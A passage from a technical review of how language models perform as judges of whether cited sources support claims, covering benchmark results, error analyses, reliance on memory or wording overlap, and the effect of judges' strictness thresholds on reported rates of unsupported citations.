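The models were less good at recognizing sound citations. False rejection rates ran from 0.183 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.470 for GPT-OSS-120B, which rejected almost half of the citations that supported their claims. These two models have similar F1 scores but make very different errors. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted about 71 citations and wrongly rejected 21, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted about 12 and wrongly rejected 54. Someone choosing between them needs to know which error is worse for the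 purpose, which F1 doesn't measure.

The benchmark's pairs all come from one report that the researchers deliberately filled with errors, so the results may not carry over to ordinary reports. The labels are also less independent of the judges than they should be, because GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were on the panel of six models that labelled the pairs before the human review. A reviewer may be inclined to agree with a unanimous panel, so a mistake that all six models make could remain as the "correct" label, and judges that make the same mistake would get credit for it.

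The panel split on 115 questions of support, and on those its members matched the reviewer's final label 43% to 67% of the time. Low agreement is expected on cases selected for disagreement, but the ranking also changed, with GPT-5.4-mini moving from sixth place to first. Leung and colleagues suggest that combining several judges could reduce the noise. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* argues that a jury doesn't solve the problem, because averaging judges with different thresholds doesn't show which threshold is right. Both points can hold, because voting can cancel out random errors without correcting a bias that most of the judges share.

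### The right case but the wrong page

Two legal benchmarks from 2026 show how much a judge's score depends on the kind of bad citation it is given. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and 3,396 claims, and asked whether each decision supported the claim, refuted it or didn't address it. The best models were 97% accurate. The task is close to the three-label one on which ChatGPT scored 55%, but these claims were synthetic and half of them contradicted the decision outright. ChatGPT had done worst on contradictions, while the newer models had more difficulty with missing support, especially when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cites.

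Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, used real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. Some of the bad examples cite a different case altogether. Others cite the right case but the wrong page, and the judge then receives the text of that page. The results for court opinions, in percent, include these:

| Judge | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations rejected | Wrong page caught minus valid rejected |
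|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 48.5 | 15.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning | 99.8 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8 | 44.3 | 7.7 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9 | 59.2 | 11.9 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 45.3 |

Every judge caught nearly all the wrong cases, but most missed between 40% and 60% of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, but only because it rejected so many citations, including a third of the valid ones. The last column corrects for this, since a judge that rejected citations at random would score zero at any rejection rate. By that measure, GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, but later models were little better than GPT-5. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5 only with extended reasoning, and Gemini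 3.1 Pro did no better than the older and lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A few of the missed "wrong" pages may well support the proposition. Three legal analysts checked a small sample of the court-opinion examples and agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time on average. The remaining 12% disagreement is far too small to explain a miss rate of 40% or more.

Studies from the autumn of 2026 still report substantial disagreement, both between model judges and humans and between different model judges. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored how well a student policy assistant's answers kept to the retrieved documents. Their kappa was only 0.40, though most answers scored near the top of the scale, which tends to lower kappa. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines whether models back their clinical claims with suitable quotations. The support rate for GPT-5.4-mini's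 answers was 61% with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 45% with Grok 4.3.

No published test appears to cover GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude models of late 2026 as judges of citations. They may well be better than earlier models, as GPT-5.2 was better than GPT-4o. But GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning did worse than GPT-5 on Verma's wrong pages, so a newer model needs its own test before anyone relies on its verdicts.

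## Judging from the source, from memory or from resemblance

A model judging whether a source supports a claim is supposed to go only by what the source contains, but it can also go by what it remembers from training or by how closely the claim's wording resembles the source's. With most citations, you can't tell which of these it used, because a well-supported claim is usually also true and worded much like its source.

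Judging from the source, from memory and from resemblance can lead to different verdicts. For example, a claim might give the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres and cite a page with the same figure. If the cited page were about beekeeping instead, only a judge that relies on memory would still accept the claim. With the original page but a claim of 530 metres, a judge that relies on resemblance would probably accept the claim, since every other word still matches. If the claim and the page both gave 530 metres, the claim would be false but supported, and a judge that relies on memory would wrongly reject it.

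| Claim | Source | Verdict from the source | Verdict from memory | Verdict from resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 metres | Tower page with 330 metres | supported | supported | supported |
| 330 metres | Page about beekeeping | not supported | supported | not supported |
| 530 metres | Tower page with 330 metres | not supported | not supported | supported |
| 530 metres | Tower page altered to 530 metres | supported | not supported | supported |

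Real judges can mix these grounds, and memory matters only when the model has learned something relevant.

### How ChatGPT's errors differed from GPT-4's

Yue and colleagues read ChatGPT's wrong verdicts from their test on New Bing's citations and sorted them by apparent cause. They attributed 79.4% of the errors to overlooking the context in the source, 13.8% to overlooking details such as numbers and dates, and 6.8% to failed symbolic operations, such as checking whether a name is on a list.

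In their example of overlooked context, New Bing wrote that people sold ketchup in the 1830s as a remedy for indigestion, diarrhea, jaundice and rheumatism. The cited passage describes the tomato ketchup that Henry Heinz created in the 1870s and doesn't mention medicine. ChatGPT answered that the passage supported the claim. Yue and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on its memory in cases like this.

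In their example of a missed detail, New Bing put the length of Norway's coastline at 100,915 km. The source gives 2,650 km for a straight line along the coast and over 25,000 km for a rough measurement that includes fjords and islands. ChatGPT accepted the claim and said that the source gave the length as 100,915 km. This is worse than missing a detail, because ChatGPT credited the source with a number that appears only in the claim.

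In the symbolic example, New Bing had wrongly named Andrew Ng as an author of a paper. Yue and colleagues classify ChatGPT's mistake as a failure to check whether Ng is among the six listed authors. ChatGPT probably wasn't relying on memory, since the paper appeared on 7 April 2023, a month after OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo, too late for the model to have learned who wrote it. It may have found the claim plausible because Ng is a well-known AI researcher, or been swayed by the paper's title, which appears in both texts. In all three examples, ChatGPT's explanation repeats the claim and attributes it to the source, so the categories may be less distinct than the percentages make them seem.

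GPT-4's errors had a different profile. Yue and colleagues attributed 30.6% to missed details, 22.2% to misreading the task and 13.9% to symbolic operations, and the remaining third to overlooked context. These percentages correspond exactly to 11, 8, 5 and 12 errors out of 36, and GPT-4's accuracy of 85.1% also implies 36 errors. ChatGPT made about 133 errors with the prompt written for AttrScore. If its percentages apply to all of them, the counts compare as follows:

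| Apparent cause | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked context | about 106 | 12 |
| Missed details | about 18 | 11 |
| Failed symbolic operations | about 9 | 5 |
| Misread task | none reported | 8 |
| Total | about 133 | 36 |

GPT-4 missed fewer details than ChatGPT, although missed details made up a larger share of GPT-4's errors. Its advantage came almost entirely from overlooking the source's context less often.

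Some of GPT-4's errors are much milder. New Bing reported an average salary of $131,930 for software engineers at Amazon, while the cited page had $132,147. GPT-4 compared the two figures, called them "very close" and accepted the claim. It had read the source correctly and differed from the annotators only in tolerating a gap of less than 0.2%, which Yue and colleagues treat as confusing "equal" with "approximately equal".

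### Confusing support with a useful answer

In one of the misread tasks, the question was when the video game GTA 6 would come out. New Bing answered that the developer hadn't officially announced a date. The cited page supports this answer, since it predicted a release in late 2024 and said there was no official confirmation. GPT-4 judged that it didn't, because the page didn't confirm an official announcement. GPT-4 had apparently looked for an answer to the question instead of support for the claim.

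Li and colleagues saw a similar confusion in AttributionBench. Adding the user's question to the prompt didn't improve GPT-3.5's average score on the seven datasets. GPT-3.5 sometimes rejected a claim that the source supported because the source didn't precisely answer the question. The prompt had instructed it not to let the question affect its judgment.

A judge sometimes needs to see the question, because a claim's meaning can depend on it. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* checks clinical claims against quotations from guidelines, and the question may contain the patient's age or lab values. The judge's prompt therefore describes the question as "CONTEXT, NEVER EVIDENCE" and forbids outside knowledge. These instructions are sensible, but the AttributionBench result suggests that a judge won't always follow them.

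### Missed details and wrong inferences

Li and colleagues also analysed 321 of GPT-3.5's errors in AttributionBench, each of which came with an explanation because GPT-3.5 had reasoned step by step. They attributed 66% of the errors to insensitivity to detail and about a quarter to the annotators having seen more of the source than GPT-3.5 had.

When GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted a claim because it was insensitive to detail, it missed details in the claim 43% of the time and made a wrong inference from the source 41% of the time. When it wrongly rejected a claim for the same reason, it missed or misread details in the source 46% of the time and failed to make an inference or summary that people would find easy 39% of the time.

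In one case, GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted the claim that a man had been an important member of the Party but became a traitor. The source suggests only that he had been one of the Party's leaders and "fell out of favor with the regime". GPT-3.5 found the relevant sentence but judged that it "aligns with" his becoming a traitor, although leaders can lose favor without betraying anyone.

The 66% can't be compared with the shares of missed details that Yue and colleagues reported, because their category covers mainly numbers, dates and times, while Li and colleagues also include events, logical connections and faulty inferences. Li and colleagues deliberately balanced their sample, taking 25 false acceptances and 25 false rejections from each of four datasets and every error from the other three. Their percentages therefore don't show how often each error occurs in normal use.

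### Why the explanations don't settle the cause

Both teams assigned causes by reading the judges' outputs. This can show that a verdict was wrong and what the judge failed to consider, but not why the judge made the mistake. ChatGPT could have accepted the ketchup claim because it remembered the story, because both texts were about ketchup in the nineteenth century, or because it tends to agree with whatever it is given. Any of these causes would produce much the same explanation. A model's explanation also isn't a reliable record of how it reached its verdict, and in the Ng case the explanation was plainly false.

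A judge can also easily reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if documents are current, and therefore scores them on the reasons they give. This catches some lucky verdicts, but it still depends on what the judge writes.

To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing and see whether the verdict changes, as in the thought experiment. Yue and colleagues' simulated contradictions could have provided such a test, since a judge that relied on memory would do much better on the false answers than on the altered passages. But the published scores combine the two kinds, so readers can't compare them.

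### Experiments on memory

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest early experiment. It tested GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003, a relative of the model in ChatGPT) and two other large models on pairs of short sentences, asking whether the second followed from the first. In this report's terms, the first sentence is the source and the second is the claim.

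They first asked each model, without any source, whether the claim was true, false or unknown. Then they kept the claim and replaced the verb phrase in the source with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the claim that Bush is a politician from Texas, but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", doesn't. Accepting a claim as supported was now nearly always an error, though a manual check found that about 10% of the new sources happened to support their claims. GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely to wrongly accept a claim if it had already called that claim true. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely, and PaLM-540B 2.0 times.

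Claims that a model has memorized may differ from other claims in ways that also make them easier to accept, so McKenna and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they changed the names. For example, "India exports tons of rice" supports "India exports rice", and the inference is just as good when "India" is replaced with "Helsinki" and "rice" with "Granny Smith apples". GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the supported claims with the original names, but only 55.3% with other well-known names and 66.5% with obscure ones. Its memory of the original claims had evidently helped it judge them correctly.

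The models did worst when their memory favored the wrong verdict. "Google bought YouTube" supports "Google owns YouTube", but the reverse doesn't hold, because a company can own something it never bought. Both statements are familiar, so a model relying on memory is likely to accept either one as following from the other. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where memory agreed with the right verdict and 10.8 on pairs where it didn't. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered changed little.

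Besides memory and resemblance, the models used word frequency, accepting a claim more readily if its verb was more common than the one in the source. This often works because specific words tend to be rarer than the general ones they imply, as with "sprint" and "run". But when the researchers hid the names and paired the sentences at random, GPT-3.5 was still 1.8 times as likely to accept a pair if the claim had the more common verb.

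These were short, artificial sentences and models from 2022 and early 2023. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer judges. It had each judge grade an answer against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge should then mark an answer that names Joyce John II correct, just as it should mark a false claim as supported if the source contains the same mistake.

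The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the judges lost when the researchers swapped in a random name or term of the same type. The columns are four collections of questions.

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
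| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

When the reference answers to SciQ's science questions were replaced, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. The biggest drop came from rejecting answers that matched the new reference. More plausible replacements reduced accuracy less.

Lee and colleagues also included a control that points to memory as the cause. When a judge's own answer to a question differed from the original reference, they made the judge's answer the new reference, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could evidently follow a substituted reference as long as it matched their memory. The losses were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

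Better prompts helped GPT-4o only partly. Firmer instructions to follow the reference cut its loss on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the losses from plausible replacements, but raised the loss from random replacements on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Reasoning seems to have given GPT-4o more opportunity to reject an absurd reference.

Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of current judges, but their own figures for GPT-5 don't fit that description, and the reasoning version of Qwen did far better than the ordinary one. It's also unclear how far the results apply to citations, because a cited page gives a judge much more text to work with than a name, and real pages seldom contain anything as odd as the random replacements.

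Fact-checking provides less direct evidence, because a fact-checker has to decide whether a claim is true, rather than whether a source supports it. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models evidence that conflicted with their earlier verdicts. When DeepSeek-v3 was confident and right, it kept its verdict against falsified evidence 71.7% of the time, compared with 40.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Resisting false evidence is useful in fact-checking, but a judge of support should assess what the source says even when it is false. Models that were confident and wrong changed their verdict in only 25% to 44% of cases when they received accurate evidence, which is more worrying for both tasks.

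*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 could reach a conclusion from memory alone on about half the claims. Biased prompts changed about half of the documents the system retrieved, yet the final verdicts shifted by only 0–4%. The paper treats this stability as robustness, but it could equally mean that the model made little use of the documents, or that the new documents contained much the same information as the old ones.

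There is good evidence that recent judges use the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looking for errors in a text without its source had a balanced accuracy of 0.565, where guessing scores 0.5. Giving it the source raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points. A judge that relied mainly on memory would have gained much less from seeing the source.

### Experiments and measurements on resemblance

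*Verify with Caution* (2025) measures resemblance by counting how many of a claim's two-word sequences also appear in the source. When the overlap was high, automatic judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers. They also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily. A judge relying on resemblance would make both kinds of error, but this is a correlation, and heavily paraphrased claims may be harder to check.

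Entailment models may depend on resemblance more than chat models do. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a small entailment model found 92.7% of the errors when the researchers organized the claims and evidence for it, slightly more than the 91.5% the chat model found. On summaries, which paraphrase their sources, the entailment model's balanced accuracy fell to 0.522, barely better than guessing.

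The judge's most common error also varies with the kind of text. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) finds that the most common error on LLM-AggreFact was being misled by shared words, at 5.3% of all examples. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it was excessive caution, at 41.4% of errors, where the judge rejected claims unless the source explicitly stated every part of them.

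Changing one detail in a claim tests more directly whether a judge relies on the claim's resemblance to its source. Leung and colleagues planted errors this way, and their eight judges reached kappas of 0.58 to 0.70 on whether the source supported the claim. A judge that accepted every claim worded much like its source would probably have scored far lower, so these judges probably didn't rely mainly on resemblance.

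### Support that has to be combined

Checking a claim is harder when its support is spread over several facts. Hu and colleagues built the CAQA benchmark to test this. They started from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them, such as a film, its director and the relation "directed by". They selected the facts that together answer a question and had ChatGPT turn them into a cited passage.

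The researchers knew which facts each answer needed, so they could edit the source and know the correct label without asking annotators. Removing a necessary fact made the support partial. Replacing the answer with something else of the same type produced a contradiction. To make a source irrelevant, they substituted different facts about the same subject, so the passage still looked related to the claim.

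The facts could combine in several ways. In a union, several facts independently support the answer. In an intersection, the answer has to satisfy several facts at once, like an actor who appeared in two particular films. In a chain, one fact leads to the next, as when a reader has to find out who directed a film and then where that person was born. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Judge | Single fact | Union | Intersection | Chain |
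|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.5 | 61.6 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4, worked examples | 74.5 | 55.9 | 47.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 58.8 | 47.0 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o, worked examples | 73.0 | 52.9 | 44.9 | 55.9 |

Both models did worse when they had to combine facts, and worked examples helped mainly with single facts. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4's four scores in the first row average 57% when weighted by the number of test examples of each type, while Hu and colleagues report 63.0% overall.

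Many of the errors look like judging from resemblance. In one example, the answer names the soundtrack of a video game, but the source mentions only a designer who worked on that game. Judges often accepted such citations because the words "video game" and the game's title appeared in both texts. They also often labelled partial support as full support. A passage missing one fact still shares most of its words with the claim, so a judge has to work out what the claim requires to detect the gap.

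Training on CAQA's own examples raised accuracy above 90%, but most of that skill didn't transfer. Vicuna-13B, an open model, scored 93.3% on CAQA after training but only 38% on 215 human-labelled examples from another benchmark. The model had probably learned to recognize how Hu and colleagues edited their passages.

A judge may find all the relevant facts and still not act on them. In one experiment from *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict with the list available to them. Some claims had substantial evidence on both sides, and the judges could answer that the evidence conflicted. When they gave a one-sided verdict instead, their own lists usually contained evidence against it. This was less common for two open-weight models, but it still happened in 27 of 58 cases for one and 13 of 37 for the other.

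## How lenient or strict the judge is

After finding everything relevant in a source, a judge still has to decide how much support is enough. A lenient judge will report fewer bad citations than a stricter one, even if both are equally good at telling strong support from weak. Differences in strictness explain many of the disagreements between judges and make published rates of unsupported citations hard to compare.

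### Ranking claims and drawing the line

A judge has to rank supported claims above unsupported ones and put its threshold, the line between "supported" and "not supported", in the right place. Suppose two judges score the same ten claims from 0 to 1 and accept every claim that scores above 0.5.

| Claim | Human label | Lenient judge's score | Strict judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | supported | 0.98 | 0.90 |
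| 2 | supported | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 3 | supported | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 4 | supported | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 5 | not supported | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 6 | supported | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 7 | supported | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 8 | not supported | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 9 | not supported | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10 | not supported | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve (ROC-AUC, or AUC). The curve plots the share of supported claims a judge accepts against the share of unsupported claims it accepts, as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a supported and an unsupported claim. Both judges order all but two correctly, because they rank claim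 5 above claims 6 and 7, so both have an AUC of 22/24, or 0.92.

Yet the lenient judge marks 20% of the claims as unsupported and the strict judge marks 60%, when the true figure is 40%. Their accuracy is the same too, because each makes two mistakes. The lenient judge wrongly accepts claims 5 and 8, and the strict judge wrongly rejects claims 6 and 7. With a threshold of 0.82 for the lenient judge and 0.35 for the strict judge, they would give identical verdicts and both would report 40%.

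Psychologists who study perception draw the same distinction, between sensitivity and response bias. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applied it to three language models in 168,000 trials of telling correct facts from incorrect ones. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, both moved the threshold and improved the ranking. So a change in a judge's verdicts doesn't by itself show whether its threshold, its ranking, or both have changed.

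A chat model usually returns only a verdict, so users can't look up or adjust its threshold as a number. The threshold depends on the model, the prompt and the claims.

### Early judges accepted too much

GPT-4 was far too lenient on AttributionBench. On the test set drawn from the search-engine audit, GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning wrongly accepted an unsupported claim in 33.2% of all items and wrongly rejected a supported one in 3.5%. Half the items are unsupported, so it accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims. The figures below are calculated from the error rates Li and colleagues published for this set.

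| Judge | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported rate it would report (true rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 8% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5, with reasoning | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-4, with reasoning | 39% | 17% | 39% |

Without reasoning, GPT-4 made more false acceptances than false rejections on all seven datasets. Part of this leniency may come from the labels. Li and colleagues counted partly supported claims as "not attributable", but in their prompt they asked only whether the reference supports the claim, without saying how to treat partial support. In the original audit, about a quarter of the citations that lacked full support were partly supported. If the test set has a similar mix, accepting every partly supported citation would account for only about 24 of GPT-4's 66 points.

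Reasoning made GPT-4 stricter on every dataset. It may also have slightly improved the ranking. If the scores behind GPT-4's verdicts followed two bell curves of equal width, one for supported claims and one for unsupported ones, the error rates in the table would imply an AUC of about 0.77 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. On that assumption, most of the change came from a higher threshold.

Li and colleagues also tried rewording the prompt for GPT-3.5, which reasoned step by step in every version. They first told it to break the claim and the source into components. In a stricter version, they added that the source had to support every component directly and explicitly, and warned against inferring too much. In the last version, they kept these instructions but also asked for a comprehensive understanding of both texts and told the model not to be too strict about vague wording. Accuracy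 and F1 rose only slightly across the seven datasets. The new wording mainly reduced one kind of error, false acceptances or false rejections, while increasing the other, which is what happens when a judge's threshold moves but its ranking of claims by support stays the same.

This may also help explain why ChatGPT's accuracy on the New Bing examples varied by almost 17 points between prompts. About two thirds of those citations should have been rejected, so any wording that made ChatGPT stricter would have raised its score. On a balanced set like AttributionBench, rejecting more good citations largely offsets the gain from rejecting more bad ones.

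Model judges are often lenient in other tasks too, a tendency that *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls "agreeableness bias". Ordinary voting among such judges did not correct it, and letting a minority of judges veto an output helped only somewhat. The paper proposes a regression that estimates the bias from examples with known answers and corrects for it.

Other judges are too strict, including some in Leung and colleagues' 2026 comparison. The smallest FLAN-T5 model in AttributionBench rejected 96% of the supported claims in one dataset.

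### One set of answers, five rates

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Taewan Goo and colleagues measured how much the reported rate of unsupported citations depends on the judge. Four open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters wrote cited answers to questions about the scientific literature, working either from a bare prompt or inside one of two research pipelines, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Five judges then scored the same answers. The most lenient judge found about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest found 14% to 18%.

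The full range from 3% to 18% slightly overstates the judge's influence, because the 3% is for the bare prompt and the pipelines' rates were a few points higher with every judge. For the same answers, the rates still differed by a factor of three to six depending on the judge.

Goo and colleagues tested the judges on 208 human-labelled pairs from SciFact, the set of scientific claims. Of these pairs, 71 (34%) are unsupported. AttrScore here is a 3-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues trained for attribution, RAGAS is a toolkit for evaluating systems that retrieve documents, and DeBERTa is a small entailment model. The last column is calculated from the two percentage columns before it.

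| Judge | AUC | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Unsupported rate it would report (true rate 34%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore (3B) | 0.88 | 90% | 54% | 25% |
| OpenScholar's judge | not given | 50% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 46% | 92% | 67% |
| RAGAS | not given | 30% | 96% | 79% |
| DeBERTa | 0.90 | 25% | 97% | 83% |

The three known AUCs are too close to distinguish with 208 pairs. GPT-4o ranked the claims no better than a model small enough to run on one graphics card, and their verdicts differed almost entirely because of their thresholds. GPT-4o's verdicts missed more than half of the good citations, but with a lower threshold it would have done about as well as AttrScore.

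GPT-4o isn't always this strict. When Rawte and colleagues reran AttributionBench, it accepted over 40% of the unsupported claims in two datasets. A model's strictness on one set of claims, with one prompt, is therefore weak evidence of its strictness elsewhere. The prompt made a large difference to AttrScore too. With the prompt that Goo and colleagues chose, it accepted 94% of supported claims and rejected 48% of unsupported ones on 802 further SciFact pairs. With another prompt, it accepted 87% of supported claims and rejected 72% of unsupported ones. They kept the more lenient prompt because they thought discarding a good citation was worse than having a person check an extra one.

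Nobody has labelled the models' answers by hand, so we don't know where the true rate falls between 3% and 18%. Goo and colleagues attribute much of the increase to false rejections, since the strict judges rejected so many good citations on SciFact. That is plausible, but the SciFact error rates clearly don't fully apply to the models' answers, because DeBERTa rejected 75% of SciFact's supported claims but flagged only 18% of 300 citations sampled from those answers.

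On that sample, the judges also disagreed about which citations to flag. The measure here is negative-specific agreement, which is twice the number of citations that both judges flag, divided by the total number of flags from the two judges. It was only 0.27 to 0.30 for the three pairs of judges, while the equivalent figure for accepted citations was 0.90 to 0.96. The published percentages imply these counts:

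| Pair of judges | Flags from each | Flagged by both | Negative-specific agreement | Highest possible with these counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Goo and colleagues explain the disagreement by different thresholds. This is mostly right for AttrScore and DeBERTa, because DeBERTa flagged nine of the 13 citations AttrScore flagged, and many others. The explanation fails for AttrScore and GPT-4o. If they ranked the citations in the same order, all 13 of AttrScore's flags would be among GPT-4o's 20, but only five are. Two judges can have the same AUC and still make their mistakes on different claims. With so few flags, the true agreement between AttrScore and GPT-4o could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.50.

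*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, gives a clearer example of judges with different thresholds. The small checker MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, a chat-model judge flagged 11.0%, and 8.7% were flagged by both. MiniCheck therefore flagged about four fifths of the claims that the chat model flagged, as one would expect if the two judges ranked the claims similarly and MiniCheck was stricter.

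### Claims with partial support

The threshold matters most for claims that a source supports only in part. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) studied these using 12,681 statement-citation pairs from the search-engine audit. Human annotators had labelled 6,616 as full support, 1,445 as partial support and 4,620 as no support. One partly supported statement was that the most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, in the Southern Ocean off the coast of Tasmania. The source confirms the humidity but not the location.

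Zhang and colleagues measured how well automatic scores separate each pair of labels. AutoAIS, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, scores a citation by the probability it gives to the answer "supported". BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning. The table shows AUCs.

| Judge | Full or no support | Full or partial support | Partial or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
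| AutoAIS | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5, three grades | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, scale from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

AutoAIS and BERTScore separated full support from no support well, but did clearly worse when one of the labels was partial support. BERTScore was better than AutoAIS at separating partial support from none, perhaps because a partly supporting source is usually at least on topic, which a similarity measure can detect. It was worse at detecting when part of a claim was missing from the source.

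Two of AutoAIS's errors show why moving the threshold can't always help. One statement says that love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership. The annotators found partial support for it, but AutoAIS scored it at 0.0004. Another says that wrist splinting, anti-inflammatory medication and surgery can treat carpal tunnel syndrome. Its source says only that early treatment can often relieve the symptoms without surgery. The annotators found no support for the statement, but AutoAIS scored it at 0.52. Any threshold that accepts the partly supported statement also accepts the unsupported one.

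GPT-3.5's scores are close to chance but probably understate its ability. In AttributionBench, it correctly judged about two thirds of the claims from the same audit, even though it also had to reject partly supported claims. Zhang and colleagues cut the sources into passages of up to 150 words and used different prompts, either of which could have lowered its score.

Whoever calculates the final rate also has to decide how to count partial support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human graders on 6,742 sentences and their citations, from systems entered in an annual research competition. Each sentence was labeled as having full, partial or no support. GPT-4o and the graders chose the same label 56% of the time. In another 15% of cases, GPT-4o chose partial support where the grader chose no support.

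| Label | Human graders | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

If partial support counts as a failure, the graders failed 59% of the citations and GPT-4o failed 54%, a fairly small gap. If partial support counts as a success, the same verdicts give failure rates of 35% for the graders and 18% for GPT-4o, which makes GPT-4o look twice as lenient.

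Whether partial support counts affects the systems' scores as well as the judge's. In *Verifiable by Construction*, most models gave quotations that at least partly supported the vast majority of their clinical claims. When only full support counted, the rates ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%. In a typical failure, the claim described the quotation accurately but added something that wasn't in it. The study's main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed closely with two human annotators on samples of 70 cases, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.81. Partial support is therefore not always hard to judge, at least when the source is a short quotation.

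Judges that agree fairly well still tend to differ over neighbouring labels. *L-MARS* (2025), which describes a legal research system, had Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 label 57 claims. Their kappa was 0.68, and most of their disagreements were between full and partial support or between partial support and none.

### Overstated claims

A claim can match its source in every detail and still be too confident or too broad. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) found that judges differ greatly over such claims. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about medicine, economics and general knowledge, and collected 11,943 claims that cited YouTube videos. Three judges received each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

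All three judges had the same prompt, which defined an overstated claim as one that exaggerates the video's certainty or scope, for example by changing "some" to "all" or dropping a "might". Depending on the subject, GPT-5.2 found 12.2% to 18.7% of the claims unsupported, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast found roughly 4% to 6%.

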